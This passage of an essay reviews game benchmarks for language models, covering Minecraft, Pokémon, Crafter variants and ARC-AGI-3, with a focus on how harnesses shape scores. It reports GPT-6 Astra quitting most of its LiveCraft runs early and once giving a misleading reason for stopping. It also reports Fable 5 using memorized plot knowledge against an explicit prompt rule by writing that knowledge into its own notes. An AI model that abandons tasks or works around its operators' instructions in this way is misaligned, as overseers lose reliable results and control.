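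Opus 5.5 earned most of its 30.3 in the early game. It scored 64.3 on wood and shelter and 76.9 on stone tools and food, but no more than 20 on iron, diamonds or the Nether. It scored 50 on the search for a stronghold, the underground structure that holds the portal to the dragon. All of those points came from making and throwing the items that show the way, and it never reached a stronghold. It scored zero on the last two stages.

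These figures all come from one run per task. A lucky jump from 20 to 100 on one stage raises the eight-stage average by ten points, so the gap between 98.9 and 94.1 isn't meaningful. The rise from 30 to 51 to 99 is more credible because all four systems improved in the same order. But single runs can't measure reliability in the sense of getting the same result again, so LiveCraft doesn't settle how reliable these systems are.

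On the community maps, Opus 5.5 scored 10.8 from the screen, 28.4 with basic tools and 39.6 with macro tools. The other three systems gained less than four points from basic to macro tools. These smaller gains make sense because the macro tools were written for survival play. A command that finds and mines iron doesn't help in a maze where the goal is a button on a wall, and a routine for killing the dragon doesn't help with jumps. In one maze, an agent playing from the screen came within three blocks of the exit button but never pressed it.

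The systems also scored lower on fast maps. On the 14 slower maps (mazes, puzzles, exploration), the four systems averaged 9.6 from screenshots and 28.0 with basic tools in real time. On the six fast maps (parkour, droppers, combat), they averaged 5 or less with every interface in real time. Pausing the game raised the fast-map average with basic tools to only 11.2.

### The clock

The table mixes several kinds of help, so the researchers also changed one thing at a time on the survival stages. To isolate time pressure, the first ablation kept the screen interface and slowed the game to half speed, then to quarter speed, and then paused it between calls. In real time, 14 to 44 seconds of game time passed between calls, long enough for a zombie to kill a character that isn't moving.

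Slowing the game did little to raise scores. Opus 5.5 rose from 30.3 to 38.4 with the clock paused, DeepSeek fell from 27.7 to 21.0, and no system completed a stage at any speed. Deaths per hour of game time fell from 10.5 to 5.7 across the four systems, though GLM's rate rose. Pausing helped much more with basic tools: Opus 5.5 went from 51.2 to 81.0 and GPT-6 Astra from 28.6 to 75.7. I think extra time helps only an agent that can already tell where it is and control its character.

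Other 2026 experiments found a much larger loss from real-time play, in games that are simpler to see and control. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, which typically needed about six seconds per call, on the same browser games played live and paused between actions. With an existing harness called VISTA, which takes one action per model call, the model succeeded in 84.1% of paused episodes and 42.9% of live ones. Zhao and colleagues then let the model write short programs that watch the screen and press keys until something unexpected happens. With this harness, it succeeded in 80.0% of live episodes. A good part of the loss from slow model calls is therefore due to the harness, and much of it can be recovered by acting through code, as Voyager did earlier, but with programs that read pixels.

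The ranking of two models can also reverse when a game keeps running while they decide. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models text descriptions of games such as Mario and Snake. When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev, a small, fast decision model, in five of six game types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51, because GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds to answer and Jev took half a second.

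Higher reasoning effort does not help with this. In *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 36 tasks in the live multiplayer game League of Legends, working from screenshots. It completed nine tasks (25.0%) at low and medium reasoning effort and six (16.7%) at high effort, where it got far fewer turns before time ran out. The difference is only three tasks, but neither of the other two models did better at high effort than at low. Two experienced human players showed that all 36 tasks were possible in the time allowed.

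### Seeing and acting

The second and third LiveCraft ablations kept the clock paused, which removes time pressure, and changed what the agent saw and how it acted. The scores are averages over the eight stages.

| What the agent sees | How it acts | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek | GPT-6 Astra | GLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshots | keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 21.0 | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| Screenshots plus a line of text on the character's state | keyboard and mouse | 55.8 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 23.7 |
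| Text only | keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 42.2 | 27.7 | 45.1 |
| Screenshots | basic tools | 32.6 | 29.8 | 16.0 | 24.4 |
| Text only | basic tools | 81.0 | 70.5 | 75.7 | 45.2 |

The first three rows differ only in how the model observes the game. Replacing the screenshots with a written list raised the scores of three of the four systems, roughly doubling them for DeepSeek and GLM. Opus 5.5 scored the same with text alone as with screenshots alone and did best with both, so it apparently gets information from the screenshots that the text leaves out.

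The text gives agents more than the picture shows, though. The basic tools' text commands can search the whole loaded area for visible blocks, and they come with the map and the notes, so part of the gain may come from better memory. The LiveCraft team suspects that memory is a major bottleneck, because screen agents earned most of their points in the first quarter of a run and then stalled. No ablation removed only the map and the notes, so memory's contribution to the gain remains a guess.

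Comparing the rows that differ only in the controls isolates the effect of action. With screenshots, swapping the keyboard and mouse for basic tools changed the scores by between −5.8 and +8.8 points. With text, the same swap added 28.3 points for DeepSeek, 42.4 for Opus 5.5 and 48.0 for GPT-6 Astra, and nothing for GLM. A command like "mine this block" is useful only if the agent can specify which block, which it does by reading off a position in the text version but by pointing at a pixel in the screenshot version. The screenshot version also used a different camera view, without the game's normal health and item display, which may have lowered scores by a few points.

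Changing only Opus 5.5's observation raised its score by 0.2 points, changing only its controls lowered it by 5.8, and changing both raised it by 42.6, so these results don't support naming a single bottleneck.

On the survival stages, the models seem to know enough about Minecraft from text but have trouble connecting that knowledge to the scene on the screen. An AI model that sorted the failures attributed 14 of the 64 screen runs to getting lost, 15 to poor control, 23 to stopping early, 10 to dying, and none to ignorance of how Minecraft works. It may have mislabeled some runs, but its labels fit the rest of the evidence. On the community maps, which have their own rules, 17 of 160 screen runs did fail for lack of knowledge.

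### Knowing where to look and what comes next

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested searching separately from seeing. Its agents had idealised vision that covered every direction and correctly named every visible block, but they would still have to search for diamonds. The models, commands and worlds stayed the same, and the main difference was whether the commands could also use blocks that the agent had never seen.

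Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs when their commands could use only what the agent had seen, and in 76% to 94% when they also had information about buried ore. Each model played ten worlds five times under each rule. The strongest model tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of runs without the hidden information, a lower rate than any of the three weaker models achieved with it. For two of the models, Yi and colleagues found that removing only the line-of-sight requirement closed more than 90% of the gap in scores.

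Voyager's mining command had the same kind of access, within 32 blocks, so some of its success at mining came from a search that the model did not do.

Planning is a further difficulty, which *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure without relying on knowledge specific to Minecraft. The study started with 3,382 small tasks, discarded those that depend on the game's peculiar rules, and combined the remaining 1,497 into 813 problems whose instructions leave out necessary steps, such as making the tool needed to mine a block. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than those in LiveCraft, completed 77.7% of the one-step problems and 12.3% of the four-step ones. If the steps were independent and each succeeded 77.7% of the time, the model would complete about 36% of the four-step problems. The gap suggests that working out unstated steps is hard in itself, although the longer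 problems may also contain harder steps.

Ju and colleagues conclude that models perceive better than they reason. I would not put much weight on this, because they did not test perception separately. Their "perception score" is the success rate on milestones that require perception, and most of those milestones also require reasoning and action. Their review of failures is more informative, and there Opus 4.6 most often failed because it couldn't find its way to the target.

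### The runs that GPT-6 Astra ended early

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall score of the four systems in LiveCraft's main setting, with 11.5 on the stages and 1.3 on the ten-hour run. But the model did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games, where it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In LiveCraft, the model quit all 16 of its screen runs on the survival stages after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes available. Across all interfaces, it quit 108 of its 168 stage and map runs early, half of them within 15 minutes, and 63 of the 108 scored zero. Its closing messages accurately reported that it had not met the objective. After two deaths on a dropper map, it wrote that it had "stopped rather than risk the remaining three lives", although unused lives were worth nothing.

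This makes a low score hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model can't do the task or that it stopped trying. LiveCraft favours the second explanation, based on the ten-hour run with basic tools. In real time, GPT-6 Astra quit after half an hour with 7.9 points. With the clock paused, it played for the full ten hours and scored 43.4, in line with the other systems. But the two runs had different clocks, and a model may well quit more often when it is stuck, in which case more time would have gained it little. GPT-6 Astra was also the only model that ran in Codex, so its quitting could come partly from the harness. Whatever the cause, the score is a fair measure of what the system achieves without supervision.

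### Mine Odyssey and the same models on a walk

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested many of the same models in Minecraft and got very different results. Its 180 tasks take place in detailed Minecraft copies of 30 real places, including Buckingham Palace, the White House and Midtown Manhattan. The agent has to visit a list of named spots in order, finding doors, stairs and ladders on the way. It sees screenshots, and the world keeps running while it thinks. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 23.9% and GLM-5.3-Flash 15.6%.

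The interface accounts for part of the difference. The agent can write scripts that combine turns, timed steps and loops, request information about the game as text, and open a map that marks the destinations. In a copy of New York's Plaza Hotel, GPT-6 Astra worked out the four moves that took it once around a stairwell, then put them in a loop and climbed three more circuits with a single command. In LiveCraft's screen interface, each of those moves would have needed its own call.

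The world is also much safer. Cao and colleagues switched off all monsters, fixed the time at noon and prevented the agent from breaking blocks. A fall can still kill the character, but a slow decision only uses up some of the six hours allowed for each task. The tasks are all of one kind, with nothing to mine, craft or fight, so a mistake usually leads to a detour rather than the loss of equipment that took an hour to gather.

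The rules for ending a run may also matter. An agent in Mine Odyssey has no action for giving up and can only claim that it has finished, at most three times. This leaves less room for the behaviour that spoiled GPT-6 Astra's LiveCraft scores.

The two benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, so comparing their results can't establish how much each factor contributes. Reasoning effort also differed. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek ran at their maximum setting in Mine Odyssey and at medium in LiveCraft, while GPT-6 Astra ran at medium in both. GPT-6 Astra went from last in Mine Odyssey to first in LiveCraft. DeepSeek had nearly matched Opus 5.5 on Mine Odyssey's survival stages when playing from screenshots, but it completed less than a third as many walks as Opus 5.5 in LiveCraft.

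The weaker models struggled to navigate even when they were shown the route. Cao and colleagues marked it on the ground with a green trail and arrows, but DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 points and GLM's did not change. Apparently these models were not failing because they did not know the way. In the White House, DeepSeek met a blocked passage and spent 142 minutes going back through the same few rooms. GPT-6 Astra entered by the same door, turned around and found another route in less than three minutes.

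## Pokémon, a game the models already know

Pokémon is the longest-running public test of language models in a game, and a single attempt can last for weeks. Most attempts use Pokémon Red or Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores a region called Kanto, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders. The game ends with battles against four trainers called the Elite Four, and then a champion. FireRed, released in 2004, is a remake of Red with the same region and plot.

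Unlike Minecraft, Pokémon mostly waits for the player, so a model won't lose a battle just because it takes half a minute over a decision. Its weakness as a test is that models have learned from the guides to Kanto that fans have been publishing for more than twenty years.

### From three badges to a finished game

In February 2025, an Anthropic employee began livestreaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. An early assessment, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), judged that it played worse than a six-year-old would. On its second attempt, the model got through Mt. Moon, a maze of caves, and won two badges. One crossing of Mt. Moon took 69 hours, according to an anonymous developer's *Research Notes* (2025), partly because the model searched a blank rock wall for a route it wrongly believed existed. On the third attempt, the model let all its Pokémon faint so that the game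 would send it back to a nearby town. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that it then deleted its notes on the cave because it mistakenly thought it had got through.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got past three badges. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first language model to finish a Pokémon game. Most of the figures below come from *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, notes that Julian Bradshaw has kept since then. The step counts for OpenAI's models come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

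| Date | Model and game | Result | Steps | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| from February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | three badges | over 200,000 | not given |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | finished | about 106,500 | 816 |
| mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (newer version), Blue | finished | 36,801 | 406 |
| mid-2025 | OpenAI's o3, Red | finished | 18,184 | 388 |
| later in 2025 | GPT-5, Red | finished | 6,470 | about 170 |
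| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | finished | not given | 325 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | finished | not given | just over 50 |

Anthropic announced the last result on 9 June 2026, on the launch page for Fable 5. It said the model had finished FireRed with "a minimal, vision-only harness" that supplied raw screenshots but no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Anthropic gave no step count, time or cost on the page. The 50-hour figure comes from Bradshaw, who puts an average human playthrough at about 30 hours. Anthropic released only two short, edited videos of the run, and one of them soon disappeared. Bradshaw sees some reason to suspect that the model's training data included recordings of earlier runs, but has too little information to be confident either way.

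### What the harnesses supplied

Each run in the table used a different harness, and some harnesses did a large part of the playing, so the table is not a reliable record of steady progress. The *Research Notes* explain what the parts of a harness are for by describing how Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ran on the same basic harness, with parts added as the models failed.

The harness wrote coordinates on the screenshot and colored the tiles that the character could not walk on. Without the colors, the models tried to walk through tables and mistook open ground for buildings. The harness also read the character's location from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. Models without this text made up a location, and models with it sometimes rejected it as wrong until the prompt included an instruction to trust it absolutely. A path-finding tool walked the character to whichever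 tile the model picked. Because a whole run doesn't fit in a prompt, the model summarized its history from time to time. At each summary, a second model call, the critic, looked for signs that the player was stuck and wrote hints. The critic helped on balance, though it sometimes repeated hallucinations from the history.

Gemini's harness went further. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it read from the game's memory which tiles were walkable. The harness's developer also kept adding instructions during the first run, such as a reminder to use the swimming move when a long route crosses water. Gemini therefore finished the game partly with the help of a person who watched where it got stuck.

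Pokémon harnesses labeled "vision-only" may give the model more than screenshots. The blogger qingze examined nine open-source harnesses in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some of the others were described as using only the screen but also passed on coordinates read from the game's memory, and in one the screenshot never reached the model.

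The extreme case is Jev, the small decision model that beat GPT-6.1 Sol in live games. In September 2026, Downing reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev had finished the game in under a week by choosing from lists of options, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. Its developer, Mathiesen, acknowledges in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide".

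Completion times from different harnesses can't be compared, because the hours depend on how fast the company's servers answer and how much text the harness sends with each call. Step counts aren't comparable either, because one harness may allow a single button press per step and another a whole sequence. Gemini's second run and o3's run, for example, took nearly the same number of hours, but o3 used half as many steps. Gemini improved between its two runs, but the second used both a newer model and a more developed harness, so we can't tell how much each contributed. GPT-5.5, with an elaborate harness, took only about an hour longer than Fable 5 to finish FireRed, although Fable 5 had to do much more of the work itself.

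### Scoring the harness and the model separately

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argue that these runs don't separate the model's ability from the harness's. They ask whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing a game in 173 hours was a better result than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four. The published runs don't show which was better. Karten and colleagues propose describing every system along five dimensions: the harness's representation of the game state, its tools, its memory, its feedback, and whether developers trained the model further for the task. Researchers can then keep the harness fixed and change the model, or the reverse.

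They did both on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first badge, which takes an average human player 1 hour 22 minutes. Their own harness includes path-finding and separate helper models for battles, puzzles and checking objectives. With that harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, the fastest of five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached the badge, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Because times varied that much with the same model and harness, the results from single runs in the table may be unreliable. When they used general coding harnesses such as Claude Code instead, the agents struggled to stay coherent over thousands of decisions.

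Karten and colleagues also found that no 2025 frontier model made real progress without a sophisticated harness, but newer models need less help. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, October 2026) tested several models on Pokémon Blue in one common harness. Three reached the first badge from screenshots: Claude Opus 5 after 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Because the models shared a harness, the threefold gap between them is easier to interpret than anything in the earlier table, although it still rests on one run each.

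### A replication with screenshots and notes

Anthropic did not publish the harness for its FireRed run, so qingze built one from the description and tested Fable 5 on 13 July 2026. On each turn, the model received one enlarged screenshot and its own notes. It could press a short sequence of buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary, and the harness replaced the history with it and discarded the old images. The model had no map, path-finding, critic or data from the game's memory. The game was a Chinese fan translation, which was the copy qingze had.

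| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First creature obtained | 72 | $1.58 |
| Parcel delivered to Professor Oak | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Pewter City reached | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| Run stopped at its limit | 2,000 | $73.50 |

This supports the first part of Anthropic's claim. A model can reach the first badge using only screenshots and its own notes. These conditions are close to those of VideoGameBench, an earlier academic test in which the best models completed 0.48% of the games.

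The run is weaker evidence for the rest of the game. qingze calls finishing it a matter of budget rather than capability, but the run covered only one of eight badges, and earlier models had also moved quickly until they got stuck on a puzzle for weeks. The cost estimate is unreliable too. qingze expects a full game to take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum, based on a 25-hour playthrough and a game clock that advanced 19 minutes in 2,000 turns. At that rate, 25 hours would take about 158,000 turns and cost about $5,800.

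The 19 minutes are also odd because the run lasted 6 hours 45 minutes, and qingze reports that the game kept running while the model thought. The small gain on the clock suggests that the game stood still between actions, which is also what the model was told in its prompt. This matters little in Pokémon, but if so, the replication lacked one of the difficulties that were supposed to make it harder than Anthropic's run.

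### Events written down before they happened

A rule marked critical in the prompt instructed Fable 5 not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon and to trust only the current screenshot and its own notes. qingze read the logs and found that the model's knowledge went well beyond both.

At turn 78, the model had its first creature, Bulbasaur, and its rival had yet to choose one. The model wrote in its notes that the rival would take Charmander and challenge it to a battle, and that it should then go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and bring it back. The rival took Charmander on the next turn, and the parcel first appeared at turn 219. Much later, the model recognized an ordinary opponent as the boy on Route 3 who has a well-known line about shorts, and tried to recall which creatures he would use. Its notes also used the English place names, although the screen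 showed only Chinese ones.

The parcel is the strongest evidence, because its name could not have come from the screen. The model must have learned it in training and used it despite the instruction. The prompt listed the notes as a trusted source, so once the model had written the remembered plot into them, it could follow the plot without breaking the rules. It still checked its expectations against the screen, and qingze points out that it never let memory override what it saw.

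The logs don't show how much the remembered plot helped, because there was no version of the model without it for comparison. Weaker models also knew the plot. The *Research Notes* describe how Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 all knew where the player meets Professor Oak, yet often mistook his assistant for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to make the scene work. Knowing the plot is therefore not enough to explain why Fable 5 got so much further with so much less help. Better vision and more usable notes are more likely explanations, even if all the models would do worse without the plot.

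The logs also don't contradict Anthropic's claim, which was about how little the harness supplied. We can't tell from the logs whether the knowledge came from ordinary fan guides or from deliberate training on the game, and qingze has no evidence for either.

### What the model learned in play

Ledges in Pokémon are low steps that the character can jump down but not climb. On Route 1, the model walked into one from below and tried different points along it until it found a gap. It then wrote in its notes that ledges are "only crossable downward" and that it should look for gaps. The note remained after every later summary, and the model did not get stuck on a ledge again.

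The model wrote the rule down after failing and used it afterwards, so in one sense it learned during the task. But guides to the game explain ledges, so the failure may only have reminded the model of something it had learned in training. It is more likely to have found the position of the gap by looking.

The model also managed its supplies in this run by applying general game sense to numbers that it could only get from the screen. When its main creature was running out of attacks, it noted that it should avoid all battles until it reached the next place to heal.

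Notes can also preserve a mistake. In an earlier test of the same harness, a small local model wrote that all movement directions failed, then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns even though it could check the live screen. qingze added a line to the prompt saying that notes are past guesses that should be tested again.

As a control, qingze ran Fable 5 in the same harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which begins in a different region. In 763 turns, with restarts that replayed the opening three times, the model never crossed the first route, even though it worked out that ledges are one-way, recorded the gaps it had tried and revised its plans. qingze concludes that the model's fluency depends on how detailed its memory of a game is, not on how well it sees.

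That goes further than the evidence. When Ashok and colleagues asked frontier models how to progress through Red and Crystal, the models answered nearly perfectly for both games. Fable 5 also knew which town it had to reach in Crystal. It struggled to cross one particular map, which either a vaguer memory of that map or ordinary trouble with seeing and steering would explain. It had long delays in FireRed too, taking 702 turns to get from the last trainer in Viridian Forest to the next city, though it may have spent some of them training its Pokémon.

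### Recognizing a game from a picture

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, tested how familiar the usual benchmark games are by showing a model screenshots and asking it to name each game and describe how the game works.

| Benchmark | Games | Named correctly | Mechanics described correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| LMGame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
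| ORAK | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena (newly built) | 12 | 0% | 50% |

A model that can name a game from one picture may also recall its rules, maps and plot. A high score on such a game can't establish transfer, because the training text may have covered that game. The model did transfer knowledge to half of the twelve games in the last row. No guide to them existed, yet it worked out their mechanics from a picture, presumably because they resemble other games. For the older games, the test doesn't show how much of the 100% is recall and how much is the same kind of inference. Lin and colleagues also tested only one representative model, and recognizing a game doesn't prove that a model uses what it knows while playing.

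Ashok and colleagues came closer to measuring that use with two fan-made Pokémon games, Brown and Prism, which have new regions and little documentation. Models that knew the steps of Red and Crystal nearly perfectly got less than 30% right for these two. An agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash then played Red and Brown. On the first frame of Red, it set its first goal, which was to walk out of town to trigger the scene with Professor Oak. Within 100 rounds it had chosen a creature, beaten its rival, reached the next city and started back with the parcel. It then got stuck because it kept trying to choose another first creature. In Brown, the agent visited the houses in the first town and talked to people, but in 100 steps it never tried the road south, where the player gets the first creature.

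The same agent with the same buttons did far better in the game whose story it knew. This is the best evidence in this group that memory contributes to playing games as well as to answering questions. However, the comparison is between two different games, and Brown's opening requires the player to leave town without being led. Gemini 3.6 Flash is also a fast model rather than Google's strongest.

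Fujinuma and colleagues compared another pair of games, Pokémon Blue and Tuxemon, a much less documented open-source game of the same type. Ten models each received a recording of a slow run and had 200 rounds to edit its button presses into a faster one. No model shortened the Pokémon run by more than 1%, while the best two cut the Tuxemon run by 6.9% and 5.9%. Four of the ten never produced an edited Tuxemon run that still reached the goal. The models' rankings on the two games had a correlation of −0.18, and Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one. This experiment is poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. All ten models finished within 1% of the same starting point on Pokémon, so their order there is mostly noise and wouldn't correlate with their order on any other game.

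A cleaner test would alter the familiar game. qingze plans to run Fable 5 in the same harness on a map it can't have memorized, where remembering that Viridian City is to the north could send it the wrong way. Mars and ARC-AGI-3 also change or hide the rules.

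## Mars and ARC-AGI-3, games whose rules must be discovered

A model that finishes Pokémon after training on twenty years of guides may have learned little while playing. A clearer test of learning takes a game the model knows and changes its rules, keeping the same objects, goals and controls. If the altered game is still fair, an agent that relies on what it has read will make mistakes, while one that learns from the results of its actions will recover.

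### How Mars alters a familiar game

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to Crafter, the simplified relative of Minecraft that Huang and colleagues later used to test Voyager. A Crafter player explores a 64-by-64 grid, sees only a small part of it at a time, and tries to unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, killing a zombie and making an iron pickaxe. Mars keeps the objects and achievements but changes what the objects do.

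Changes to the terrain affect where materials lie and what is safe to walk on. For example, lava may be harmless. Changes to survival affect creatures and food, so cows may attack and zombies may be good to eat. Changes to the task rules affect what the player gets from a block, which tool is needed to collect it, and which materials are needed to build things. In some of these worlds, stone yields diamonds, a table requires two diamonds, or the player can't drink water without a sapling.

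Random changes can easily make a game impossible, for example if collecting wood requires a wooden pickaxe and making the pickaxe requires wood. The Mars generator therefore checks the requirements behind every achievement for such deadlocks and simulates whether the world holds enough of each material. Tang and colleagues had skilled Crafter players try the seven altered worlds in the study. After five episodes of practice, the players earned rewards of 16 to 18, with 22 achievements available.

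### What GPT-4 agents did in 2024

GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the original game, Crafter. Tang and colleagues then ran four agents on a January 2024 version of the model, nine times in each world. They gave the agents text descriptions instead of images and told them in the prompt that some rules differed from Minecraft's.

ReAct and Reflexion are two of the general designs that Voyager had beaten. The skill library agent is a simplified version of Voyager that stores successful plans. The fourth agent extends the skill library agent with a step called induction from reflection. After each subgoal, GPT-4 reviews what happened and writes down any game rules it can infer, and the harness makes those rules available in later prompts.

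The table gives average rewards. An agent earns one point per achievement, plus or minus a tenth of a point for each point of health it gains or loses.

| World | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill library | Skill library with rule induction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Crafter | 7.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| New terrain | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| New survival rules | 6.4 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| New task rules | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
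| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and task rules | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Survival and task rules | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The model is nearly three years old, so its scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. New terrain made almost no difference, while new task rules lowered rewards far more, especially for the skill library, which fell from 8.0 to 1.5. With all three kinds of change, every agent's reward was close to zero. Unfamiliar rules account for only part of the gap between the agents and the human players, since no agent scored above 9.0 even in ordinary Crafter.

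Rule induction raised the average reward across the altered worlds by 1.3 points. It also raised the reward by 1.0 in ordinary Crafter, which had no new rules to learn, so some of the gain may come from reflecting on play in general. The gain was about four points in worlds with new task rules and in worlds where terrain and survival changed together, but the reward fell by 1.5 with new terrain alone. Rewards often varied by two or three points between runs of the same agent, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

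### Why the agents kept to the old rules

In the world with new task rules, wood came from grass. The skill library's planner told the agent to mine a tree, but the agent apparently mined grass by accident and received wood. Because the task had succeeded, the library stored and reused the plan "mine the tree block to get wood". Voyager's judge could make a similar mistake, but Voyager stored the program that had run, whereas the Mars version stores a plan that the model may not have followed.

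GPT-4 also rarely tried actions that make no sense in ordinary Crafter. In one world, a player could get coal from a diamond block with bare hands. GPT-4 did not try this without the iron pickaxe that ordinary Crafter requires, so it never got evidence that the rule had changed. When an agent did mine a diamond block by accident and received coal, it still recorded that interacting with the block "collects the diamond". After five episodes, the rule library contained at most 28% of the true rules, and at most 68% of its entries were correct, as graded by GPT-4 itself.

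Two more experiments with ReAct help to separate finding the rules from using them. In the world with new survival and task rules, Tang and colleagues gave the agent a correct list of the rules, and its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, about halfway to the 7.9 it earned in ordinary Crafter with a list of the ordinary rules. The remaining gap may reflect trouble acting against expectations, or the altered world may be harder. In one log, GPT-4 correctly noted that a table requires two diamonds, then planned to gather more wood for it.

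In the other experiment, the agent received the rules of ordinary Crafter, which the model already knew, while playing in the world with new task rules. Its reward was 1.8, compared with 5.0 when it received no rules.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns learned rules into code to make them harder to ignore. Before each action, a language model predicts whether the action will work, and any learned rule that contradicts the prediction overrides it. The average reward over the seven altered worlds rose to 6.7, compared with 5.5 for induction from reflection. Nearly three quarters of that lead comes from the world with new survival rules, where WALL-E 2.0 scored 13.8 and induction from reflection scored 7.7. WALL-E 2.0 did slightly worse than induction from reflection in the three worlds that combined two kinds of change, and it scored only 1.3 in the world that combined all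 three. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules are too narrow to capture more complex mechanics.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the games without instructions

A model playing an altered game can still use what it knows about the original. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, instead designed new abstract games for ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The games are turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

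The best models failed almost completely at first. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The analysis covered 160 runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The models could often tell what an action had changed but failed to infer a general rule from it, and they sometimes mistook the game for another one. Interviewed in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt of ARC Prize described early models that took the game they were playing for Battleships or Pac-Man and could not drop the idea. A new game prevents models from recalling the right answers, but they can still misapply what they remember of other games.

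ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, and the model's best score with it was 62.7%. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and the model's best score with it was 99.9%.

Changing the harness affected scores more than changing the amount of reasoning. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the condensed history probably accounts for part of the improvement. The provider adapter's best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the standard harness's best run.

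With the provider adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out people who gave up on a level, but it counts only actions, not how much a player thinks between them. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

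### The notes GPT-6 Astra wrote

As it played, the model kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, it referred to colored mechanisms by number and wrote a plan of three changes in order, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", gave the coordinates of the control that rotates a mechanism. In a different game, the notes recorded the turn number and the player's position, inventory and facing direction.

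These notes serve the purpose that the rule library was meant to serve in Mars, but they are much more precise. A rule such as "interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond" can go unchecked for a long time. A note that a particular control shortens a mechanism is easy to test on the next turn, and if it is wrong, the plan soon fails.

ARC Prize also ran the model in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

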